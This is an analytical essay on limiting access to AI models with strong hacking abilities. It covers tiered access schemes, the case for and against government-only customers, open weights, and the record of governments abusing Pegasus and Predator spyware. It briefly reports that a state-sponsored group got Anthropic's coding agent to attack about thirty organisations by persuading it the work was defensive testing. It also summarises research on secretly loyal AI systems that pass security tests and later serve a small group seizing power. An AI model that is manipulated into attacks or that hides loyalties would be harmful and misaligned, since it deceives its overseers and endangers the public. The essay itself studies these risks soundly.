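Under Manage Access, filters stop most users from getting a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is real. Researchers who look for flaws in open-source software can get one if they verify their identity and accept closer monitoring. Even with these limits, tens of thousands of people could qualify for access.

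The example for Deny by Default is a scheme in which only the model's owner, possibly a government, uses the model to test other organisations' defences. This testing can take human experts weeks or months, and few people can do it well. But the organisations would have to let the owner into sensitive systems, and if an intelligence agency were involved, they might fear that it would keep any flaws it found secret for its own use.

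Defenders may also need money. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* makes this case for open-source maintainers, who face a large number of flaws discovered by AI. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing as a whole and donated another $4 million to open-source organisations.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) extends the idea from hacking to all AI. Its bottom tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone can download anonymously. The middle tier, for research and business, has identity checks and monitoring that increase with the model's capability. The top tier reserves the most capable models for vetted organisations, whose access would be recorded and revocable. These could include aviation and finance companies as well as defence bodies.

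A model's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the bottom tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain argue that top-tier weights should stay private, citing an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200.

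Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers. This would address a weakness in voluntary schemes, where customers may prefer whichever developer monitors them least. To define tiers across borders, they suggest a standards organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that computers use to communicate. But companies may have less reason to follow access tiers than internet standards, because ignoring the tiers may gain them customers, while ignoring internet standards leaves them with products that don't connect to anyone else's.

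### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic's reasons for limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview closely fit the general argument. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons. Anthropic worried most that the model could turn flaws into working parts of an attack and then join those parts into a complete one. Spyware vendors also charge largely for joining flaws together. In a later test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Speed matters even with disclosed flaws, because attackers can use them against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

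The argument also has an economic version, which does not depend on a single catastrophe. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that well-funded hackers could already break into most systems but often didn't bother, because skilled people are expensive and layered defences make the work tedious. Many organisations are safe mainly because attacking them isn't worth the money and effort. A cheap model with the same skills as those hackers would remove that protection from all of them at about the same time.

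Anthropic also lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that the company would not release Mythos publicly until it could control the most dangerous capabilities. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to avoid blocking legitimate work, yet it released Fable 5 to the public within the next ten days.

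The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic accepted less precision in order to release Fable 5 earlier. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the company admitted that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and would divert some legitimate work too.

Finally, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "head start", as its *Project Glasswing* puts it. By early June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

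By June, Anthropic considered the main bottleneck to be confirming, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If rivals catch up within 6 to 12 months, as the company expected, a browser maker will have ample time to fix its product and distribute the update, but many of the power and water systems that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about will still be exposed. A short delay therefore gives the least protection to some of the systems that most need it. Anthropic's decision to add power and water companies to Glasswing should help if those companies can install the repairs.

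### Why governments in particular?

Most of these proposals would give access to private companies and researchers as well as governments. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the weights of models that could serve as weapons among "responsible states", but would also let vetted scientists use dangerous capabilities. They reject nationalising AI development and prefer compulsory testing and legal liability to licensing.

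Governments can also control access without being the only customers, as the US government did with Mythos 5 in June (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Even if officials should approve or test a model, it does not follow that their own agencies should be able to use it, much less that nobody else should.

Supporters of giving governments special access can offer three reasons. One is legal authority, which is also the clearest reason for selling spyware only to states. But a hospital needs no warrant to test its own network, so legal authority is a poor reason to deny it a model that finds security flaws.

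Another reason to limit access is that governments already have **secure facilities**, including classified networks, and they vet and monitor the people who handle weapons secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that officials must help test AI safeguards because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. A private laboratory cannot properly check whether a model reveals a secret that its staff are not allowed to know. The case for government access is very strong for this kind of testing, but weaker for ordinary software, where the company that wrote the code usually knows most about it.

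The third is **responsibility for defence**. Governments have to protect the public from attack, so they need to know what an enemy could do with the same model. That justifies giving them access, perhaps early, but not excluding the companies that own power stations or write software, because an agency that finds a flaw usually needs one of those companies to fix it.

Selling only to governments therefore makes most sense for tools whose main purpose is breaking into other people's devices, and for work that requires classified knowledge. For a general model that finds and repairs flaws, the same reasons favour selling to a wider group of customers that includes governments.

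### What the argument needs to be true

Limiting access to a model reduces harm only if excluded users have few substitutes. Epoch AI, a research group, notes the objection that another model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. The objection is serious, but it can support two conclusions. Attackers may already have had a substitute, so the limits on Mythos achieved little, or GPT-5.5's own safeguards may have kept most attackers from using it as a substitute.

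Leakage must also be small, or at least slow. The more customers a developer approves, the more accounts there are to steal, and even the best-protected customers are attractive targets. How much leakage is acceptable depends on the danger. A leak in the fifth month spoils only part of the benefit if the aim is to give software makers a few months' head start, but a single leak could be enough to defeat an effort to keep a pathogen design from terrorists. But relatively few people need help with dangerous pathogens for legitimate work, so a strict and lasting limit would hinder less legitimate work in biology than in computer security.

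The approved customers must also be tolerable. "Responsible states" is a much narrower category than "governments". The nonproliferation argument offers the most guidance on great powers and pariahs, and little on a government that nobody would call a pariah but whose police would use a hacking tool against journalists. If a seller approves every government, responsible or not, much of the reason for trusting its list is gone.

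## The case that government customers are the greater danger

Many of those who investigate spyware attacks regard government customers as a serious danger. They include Citizen Lab (a research group at the University of Toronto), Amnesty International, Access Now and several UN special rapporteurs (independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to report on particular rights). They argue that being a government does not make a customer safe, and most want sales to stop until much stricter rules exist. None proposes selling spyware to everyone instead.

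### Motive, power and blocked redress

A criminal who breaks into a phone usually wants money, whereas a government may want to know who is talking to a journalist or what an opposition party is planning. Citizen Lab disputes vendors' claim that such uses are exceptions. Scott-Railton told American lawmakers that a decade of investigations shows abuse is "a persistent feature of any hacking technology when sold widely" (*John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2022). When Citizen Lab reviewed all the targets of particular exploits over a period, a substantial fraction appeared to be cases of states spying on one another, not of the crime and terrorism investigations that vendors advertise.

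Contracts that limit customers to counter-terrorism help less than they seem to. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, points out in *Global Regulation of the Counter-Terrorism Spyware Technology Trade* (2023) that states have never agreed on a definition of terrorism and that some stretch their own to cover dissent. Even if a vendor's contract defines terrorism more narrowly, the customer decides who fits the definition.

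A state can also act on what it learns. A blackmailer who reads a dissident's messages can threaten to publish them, but a security service can arrest her and everyone she wrote to. *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), David Kaye's report to the UN Human Rights Council as special rapporteur on freedom of expression, links targeted surveillance to arbitrary detention, sometimes to torture and possibly to extrajudicial killings. Some spyware can alter files on a phone without leaving a record. Ní Aoláin doubts that anyone could use such a product lawfully, because a court could not rule out that the police had planted the evidence.

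Government surveillance also harms people whose phones are never monitored. Amnesty International cites research that activists who fear they are being watched, even without proof, become less willing to criticise the government, organise protests or send emails. A reputation for spying is therefore much more useful to a repressive government than to a gang.

If a criminal hacks someone's phone, the victim can go to the police, but that is little help if the police did it. Kaye's report lists the obstacles to suing: many legal systems don't allow claims against the government, courts defer to it on national security, and victims may discover the surveillance only after the time limit has passed. A European Parliament inquiry, quoted in Lubin's *Regulating Commercial Spyware* (2023), described authorities in EU countries citing national security and denying that a file existed or destroying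 it, after which prosecutors declined to investigate because the victim lacked evidence. Suing a foreign government can be harder still. An American court turned away a Maryland man who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer, although in 2022 an English court let a claim against Saudi Arabia proceed.

The usual reply is that courts in democracies can limit abuse, because a judge can refuse a warrant and a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, accepts the record of abuse but considers spyware vital against terrorism and other serious crime when the police work under the rule of law. The evidence from Europe on how well these checks work is not encouraging. The European Parliament's inquiry concluded that EU governments had used spyware on their own citizens for political purposes and to cover up corruption. Still, an elected parliament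 held that inquiry and published the result, which few autocracies would allow.

Kaye considers a judge's approval necessary but insufficient. He also wants the public to have a say before an agency buys the technology, as Oakland, California, requires. Better evidence could show how often such checks stop abuse, but whether it is enough to catch abuse afterwards depends on how much weight one gives to harm that can't be undone, such as the police learning the name of a journalist's source.

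### The call for a moratorium

Kaye's 2019 report urged states to immediately halt the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until safeguards that comply with human rights were in place. Spyware depends on flaws that phone makers keep repairing, so without servicing it would gradually stop working, even for governments that already owned it.

States largely ignored him. In July 2021 Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a journalists' organisation, exposed the use of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and politicians. UN News' *Spyware* reports that eight UN-appointed experts then repeated the call for a moratorium. So did about 150 civil society organisations, including Access Now and Amnesty, in a letter reproduced in BHRRC's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations & independent experts* (2021). In April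 2022 Costa Rica became the first country to support a moratorium.

Kaye set out what would have to change first. In countries that buy the tools, the law should allow their use only where necessary for a legitimate aim and forbid it against journalists by default. Those governments should also give victims an effective remedy. Exporting governments should consult the public on licences and refuse them to any company that cannot show it follows the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which are otherwise voluntary. The companies would have to build in alarms for misuse and a "kill switch" to stop it. They would also have to publish the main findings of their audits, report abuse to an oversight body and give victims a way to seek compensation.

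Ní Aoláin adds requirements for the software itself:

- The operator must be able to collect only the data that an investigation needs.
- The software must not automatically collect data about the target's contacts.
- It must contain mechanisms to prevent harmful use, such as alarms and kill switches.
- It must keep a permanent record of everything the operator does, which nobody can edit, with an identifier that tells a court who made the product and who bought it.

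She argues that no regulation could make spyware without these features compatible with human rights. The permanent record would let a judge check what a customer did even where the vendor cannot, but only where judges are independent enough to demand the record.

In his testimony, Scott-Railton asked for sanctions, a ban on federal business with the worst vendors, stricter export controls and a lifetime ban on American intelligence staff working for foreign hacking companies. These measures fall short of a moratorium. He thought people could slow the technology's spread but could not put it "back into the box".

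Lubin suspects that the moratorium is really a permanent ban. He discloses that he discussed his paper with NSO Group staff, among others. He writes that none of the moratorium's supporters except Ní Aoláin has ever proposed what acceptable spyware would look like. This is unfair to Kaye, whose 2019 report contains a long list of conditions. But Kaye also wrote in 2022 that no government should have such a tool, so Lubin's suspicion has some basis.

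Lubin's practical objections are harder to answer. Encryption now stops the police from reading many messages in transit, and he asks how they are supposed to fight serious crime without spyware. If they could not break into individual phones, he argues, they would make software companies build in permanent access, which would weaken security for everyone. This is a good argument against refusing every government, though spyware also weakens security, since it works only while flaws in everybody's phones stay open. The argument also depends on how many crimes the police solve with spyware that they could not have solved without it, which outsiders mostly cannot check. Even with good figures, people would disagree about how many arrests could justify exposing one innocent person's private life.

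Lubin also argues that if democracies stopped selling, China, Russia and Iran would sell more, with even less oversight. Scott-Railton's account supports only part of the claim that states would build or buy such tools anyway. He says that less than twenty years ago only a small set of states could hack phones this well, and that many of today's customers have money but lack the trained specialists to do it themselves. These governments would have to buy elsewhere, so the effect of a moratorium would depend on how good the remaining products were and who would sell them. Answering that factual question would not change the mind of someone who thinks it wrong to equip a persecutor even if a competitor is willing to do it.

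### How exclusive access to AI could help a small group seize power

Spyware helps a government watch people, but the government still needs police officers to make the arrests. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it, needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse.
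2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, and its builders or owners could make it loyal to one person.
3. A few people with exclusive access to the best systems would also have superhuman help with designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and hacking.
4. They could use this advantage to gain more power until they could stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

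The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An army of machines might not refuse. Davidson and his co-authors consider both open and secret loyalty in AI systems. A head of state might openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company might instead build military systems that pass every security test and later act on those leaders' behalf.

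This reverses the nonproliferation argument, because the people Davidson and his co-authors worry about are already powerful. Restricting a model to one government may reduce the danger from terrorists but increase the danger from that government. Withholding the model from all customers does not solve the problem either, because the developer's leaders then have exclusive access.

The argument concerns systems far more capable than a chatbot that reads classified documents, because an agency that uses Claude Gov still needs its staff. The danger also depends on how long exclusive access lasts. If competitors catch up as quickly as Anthropic expected with Mythos, a small group has little time to turn its lead into lasting power. But Davidson and his co-authors worry that the lead could grow once AI does most of the research that improves AI.

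They want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, test models for secret loyalties and share the most capable systems with several independent parties, which could include a legislature or an oversight body as well as the defence ministry. They do not propose keeping AI from governments, but they want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and supervise the leading developers more closely. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal AI could not take over every system at once.

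Courts are a weaker safeguard here than they are against spyware. Their orders work because officials and soldiers obey them, and advanced AI might let a government do without those people. A better reply is that rival states will build these systems anyway, which seems likely, so a democracy without them could not defend itself against foreign attack. But this is a reason for a government to have advanced AI, not for one small group within it to have AI that nobody else can examine.

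Sharing also increases the risk of leaks. The size of that risk depends on security, which people can measure. Deciding how much risk of a terrorist catastrophe to accept in exchange for a lower risk of permanent dictatorship requires a value judgement.

### Choosing trusted partners in secret

A government can also abuse its power to decide who else gets a model. The United States has not published its framework for early access to frontier models or its list of "trusted partners". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that the director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers. Early access helps companies repair software and get ahead of competitors. If officials can grant it by secret criteria, they can give it to friends and deny it to critics, and a company they turn away cannot show why.

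Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects that only technology companies know the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be arbitrary. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval. None of the critics Nolan quotes accuses the administration of retaliation, but that accusation has come up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

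The mere suspicion of favouritism can discourage criticism, so Amnesty's point about activists applies to companies too. An executive who suspects that her firm could lose its place for speaking out has a reason to keep quiet, even if officials would never have punished the firm.

The best defence of the secrecy is that thieves would learn from a public list whose accounts to attack, and foreign rivals could learn from public thresholds what American agencies consider dangerous. Somebody also has to choose who gets access, and companies choose privately too. Before the government became involved, Anthropic picked its own Glasswing partners and could have favoured its best customers. But the government, unlike Anthropic, can also investigate, regulate or prosecute the firms it leaves out.

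Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have played favourites without seeing the list and the reasons behind it. Whether people should have to trust a process they cannot check is a separate question of values. Lori Trahan, the member of Congress who objected to the June approvals, wants a civilian agency to take charge so that others can see and question its decisions. Such an agency could publish the criteria, keep the partners' names secret and give each rejected applicant written reasons that a judge with a security clearance could review.

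## The case for wide access and stronger defences

Many critics of access limits think that excluded users will soon have equivalent tools anyway. They would rather let far more defenders use the strongest models to fix weaknesses before attackers catch up. Some want identity checks and monitoring, while others want weights that anyone can download. None of the critics discussed here wants to sell only to governments.

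### Why dangerous abilities get cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the nonproliferation argument, including the danger of a catastrophic attack. She rejects only the conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent powerful models from spreading.

The price of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the price of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, so a rule meant to stop that attack has to cover more people and machines every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Because ordinary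 soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Against cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power and water systems, build the new capabilities into ordinary security software and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

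She supports some restriction too. Keeping a new model private and letting open equivalents follow months or years later lengthens the buffer, as does testing that gives earlier warning. She admits that the buffer may still be too short. For instance, someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, and no access rule could help then.

Knowledge can spread without anyone copying a model. In December 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their cryptographic findings, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The two companies had found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing research. Her position leaves room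 for keeping an attack secret while people replace the vulnerable encryption.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as their general answer to catastrophic risks. After Project Glasswing began, they returned to the subject in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* and estimated that the best models were ahead of publicly available ones by "at most a few months, not years".

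Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable bottleneck. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable hosted ones, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and recall that the United States once put export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

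Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But with a fuzzer, an expert typically still has to turn a crash into an attack. Mythos could find flaws and turn them into attacks, which is largely why Anthropic withheld it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

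Supporters of wide access would focus biological defences on what an attacker still needs after getting advice, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. Screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Better defences can also reduce the harm done by approved customers and by anyone with a leaked copy, which customer lists do not address. Repairing a flaw stops a ministry's spyware as well as a criminal's. But getting flaws repaired is hard. The US government restricted Anthropic's models with one letter to one company, whereas protecting hospitals takes legislation, money and work by thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the government is bad at this. If that does not change, a few months' restriction may be worth having because the government can impose one.

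### Broad access with identity checks

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few selected partners. The company expects AI with strong hacking abilities to become available worldwide almost regardless of what American developers do, so it wants to get the tools to defenders first, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful ones. Small hospitals and water utilities that could not run such models themselves would get help through security companies and other intermediaries. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

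In May, OpenAI illustrated its access levels with a published flaw in React, widely used software for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. Approved defenders could get one to check that a repair worked, but they also needed GPT-5.5-Cyber to have the model run it against a live system. OpenAI still blocked approved defenders from getting help with stealing passwords or spreading malware. It said it expected to broaden access as its checks improved.

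In practice, OpenAI also chooses who gets its strongest tools, and Anthropic now accepts individuals in its lowest tier, so the two companies' policies are closer than they were in April. Both companies also recommend wide use of products they sell.

OpenAI's objection to government approval follows from the same argument. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the process kept the company's best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners who needed them. The company accepted the limit as the surest way to a general release, which followed about two weeks later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two-week delay probably did defenders little harm. A standing approval process would be a bigger burden because it would apply to every release and officials could make the wait longer. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class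 models* reported that security leaders had already argued that the June directive against Anthropic put defenders at a disadvantage.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely on a hosted model whose developer can watch and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its safeguards and train it further for hacking. If he is right, limits on hosted models mostly hurt defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it.

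Attackers do sometimes use monitored models, though. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's hosted coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025, after convincing the model that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic detected the campaign, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

### The case for open weights

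On 24 July 2026, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI published a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter argues that open weights lower costs and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. On security, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It says open weights let many more researchers look for problems and develop safeguards.

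The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) and appealed to lawmakers again in December, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. It points out that defenders can run an open model on their own computers. This helps organisations that cannot send sensitive code to another company, and no government can switch the model off overnight, as happened to Fable 5.

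BSA wants responsibility to depend on how an organisation uses a model, whether or not its weights are open. This use-based control requires someone who can see how the model is being used, and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. Authorities can prosecute a hacker after an attack, but later prosecution would be a poor safeguard against someone making a pathogen. The July letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

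Most of the benefits the industry describes would remain if a developer delayed publishing the strongest hacking model. A hospital would still save money, and researchers could still study the model, if the developer released the weights after defenders had used it for several months. The economic argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a delay.

### What a short delay can achieve

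The best reply to the critics is that restriction helps even though it gains only months, because the delay gives people time to test and distribute software repairs properly. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restriction to a Covid lockdown. Hospitals struggled when patients arrived faster than staff could treat them, and software makers may face the same problem when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Rushing the repairs is dangerous too, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

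Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon also argue that extra time does not protect anyone by itself. China, for example, kept Covid out for about two years, but too few elderly people took the vaccine, and many died when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme that picks the most important defenders, turns models into tools that organisations such as water utilities can use, and sends engineers to install them. The US health research agency ARPA-H already runs a project that is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment.

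Whether broad verified access protects more systems than a short list of customers depends on how fast defenders make repairs and how soon attackers get the same capability. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 systems need repair. With a short list, defenders repair 5 a month and attackers get a comparable tool after 8 months, when 60 systems are still exposed. With broad access, defenders repair 10 a month, but stolen accounts and jailbreaks give attackers the capability after 5 months, when 50 are still exposed. Broad access is better in this case, but if it gave attackers the capability after only 3 months, 70 systems would still be exposed and the short list would be better.

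In general, broad access leaves fewer systems exposed if it speeds up repairs by a larger factor than it shortens the delay. Publishing the weights immediately cuts the delay to zero, so all 100 systems are exposed at once. Attacks with older tools during the delay, which the example ignores, would strengthen the case for faster repairs.

A developer won't know these rates in advance, which is a reason to start with few customers. It can add more later if repairs are going too slowly. If it approves too many, it can close their accounts but cannot take back the exploits they have already made. After an open release, it cannot cut off access either.

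### Where the two sides agree and what divides them

The two sides agree on more than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the extra time to strengthen infrastructure, and Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but it joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both give defenders early access and prohibit some uses for every customer.

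One factual disagreement is over how long the buffer lasts. ThreatBeat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* estimates that defenders have three to five months before foreign adversaries use comparable tools at scale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. These figures measure different things, and none shows when an ordinary criminal could do what Mythos did in April. A model can also catch up on general tests while remaining well behind at writing exploits, as British and American testers found with the open-weight Kimi K3 in July. The useful measurement for access policy is how long other models take to match the frontier on each dangerous task.

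The other question is how much wider access would speed up repairs. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* agrees with Anthropic that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. If so, giving thousands more people a model that finds flaws could add to the maintainers' backlog, and paying for more maintainers might do more good than changing the access rules. A more pessimistic article in War on the Rocks argues that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time, which would make any extra month of restriction more valuable.

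Developers and governments could test much of this. They could track how many hospitals and utilities had installed a repair three, six and twelve months after a model found the flaw, and compare organisations that had direct access to the model with similar ones that did not. Developers could also publish how often they catch verified customers misusing their access. If misuse is rare and access speeds up repairs, the case for giving more customers access becomes much stronger.

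## How often governments have abused the surveillance tools they bought

Spyware sales are the best evidence of how government customers behave when a company sells them a powerful tool. Governments in 74 countries are known to have bought spyware or phone-extraction tools. In about 20 of those countries, forensic examiners have found traces of such tools on the phones of journalists, activists or opposition politicians, and other evidence points to the government. The real number of countries with such abuse is probably higher. Nobody outside the trade knows what share of uses is abusive, because successful police work stays secret and some abuse is never discovered.

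Abuse here means spying on people because of their journalism, activism or politics. Some of it was legal where it happened.

### Pegasus in Mexico

Mexico was one of NSO Group's earliest customers. The army bought Pegasus in 2011, and the federal attorney general's office signed a contract worth about $32 million in 2014. NSO promised that customers would use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, and Mexico had an obvious reason to want it because of the drug cartels. Feldstein and Kot also link Mexico to the vendors FinFisher, Hacking Team and QuaDream.

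In 2017 Citizen Lab and Mexican rights groups examined text messages that journalists and campaigners had received in 2015 and 2016. A typical message mentioned a death or an unpaid bill and linked to a server that Citizen Lab had already connected to Pegasus. The recipients included Carmen Aristegui, a journalist who had exposed a scandal over the president's family home; her son, who was still a minor; and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. Another target was a group of international experts investigating the 2014 disappearance of 43 students. They had criticised the official investigation run by the attorney general's office, a known Pegasus buyer, which gave the office a motive to read their messages.

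The links proved that somebody had tried to infect these phones with Pegasus, but not that the attempts had worked or which agency had made them. Stronger evidence came in 2022, when Citizen Lab and the Mexican digital-rights group R3D reported actual infections from 2019 to 2021. The victims were two journalists and a human rights defender who had all worked on abuses by the armed forces. The infections took place under a new president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who had promised that his government would not spy on its critics.

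Prosecutors tried only one man, a former employee of a company that acted as a middleman for Pegasus. A judge acquitted him in January 2024 but accepted that someone had spied on Aristegui.

### Pegasus in the European Union

Israel's export authority normally requires a human rights assessment of each buyer, but Feldstein and Kot report that it exempts EU member states, which were supposed to be safer customers. They also cite a count of 22 Pegasus customers in at least 14 member states by Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's spyware inquiry.

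In Spain, attackers targeted or infected the phones of more than 65 people with Pegasus or Candiru, a similar product, between 2017 and 2020. The targets included Catalan politicians and activists, and Feldstein and Kot think the national government probably targeted them for supporting independence. In Poland, the leader of the Law and Justice party admitted that the country had bought Pegasus, which was used against opposition leaders. In Hungary, the targets included journalists, lawyers and media owners.

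Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and MEP, was a substitute member of the inquiry into these abuses from March 2022 to July 2023. In May 2026 he contacted Citizen Lab, which examined data from his iPhone. In *Espionage Against the European Parliament*, Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues (2026) concluded with high confidence that a Pegasus customer had infected the phone around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023.

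When the first infection occurred, members were exchanging drafts of the inquiry's report, which in 't Veld presented 18 days later, and planning a visit to Greece and Cyprus. Kouloglou was in hospital for surgery that day, and one of his visitors was Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who had himself been a victim of spyware. The Pegasus operator could have obtained the drafts, the travel plans and anything the two men or the doctors said near the phone.

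Scott-Railton and colleagues do not name the government responsible. They found no indication that it was the Greek government, and know of no evidence that Greece ever had Pegasus. The attackers behind the first infection used an email address that also appears in an earlier campaign against Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists in exile. Pegasus was active on Kouloglou's phone in both Greece and Belgium, which suggests a customer whose licence covered several EU countries. This narrows the possibilities, but only NSO and its customers know which governments had such a licence.

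Spyware customers had already targeted other MEPs, including several Catalans and Nathalie Loiseau, who chaired the security and defence subcommittee. Kouloglou is the first person publicly known to have had Pegasus on his phone while serving on the inquiry. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026) called on the EU to act, but TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU’s own spyware investigator* reported that the European Commission had stayed silent and that most of the inquiry's 2023 recommendations remained unanswered. In 2026, Spain's High Court closed an investigation into the use of Pegasus against Spanish politicians, complaining that Israeli authorities had not cooperated, according to TechCrunch's *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*.

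### Predator in Greece

In Greece, people still dispute who bought Predator, spyware made by Intellexa. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, has said that the company provides its technology "only to governments and law enforcement agencies", the Greek newspaper To Vima reported. The Greek government has repeatedly denied buying or using Predator. According to The Record, local media named the alleged purchaser as Krikel, a private company that supplied surveillance tools.

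Whoever operated Predator aimed it at more than 90 people in 2020 and 2021. The targets of the wider surveillance included government ministers, military officials, Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, who led an opposition party and sat in the European Parliament. Citizen Lab confirmed infections on the phones of Koukakis and Artemis Seaford, a former manager at Meta (*Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison*, 2026).

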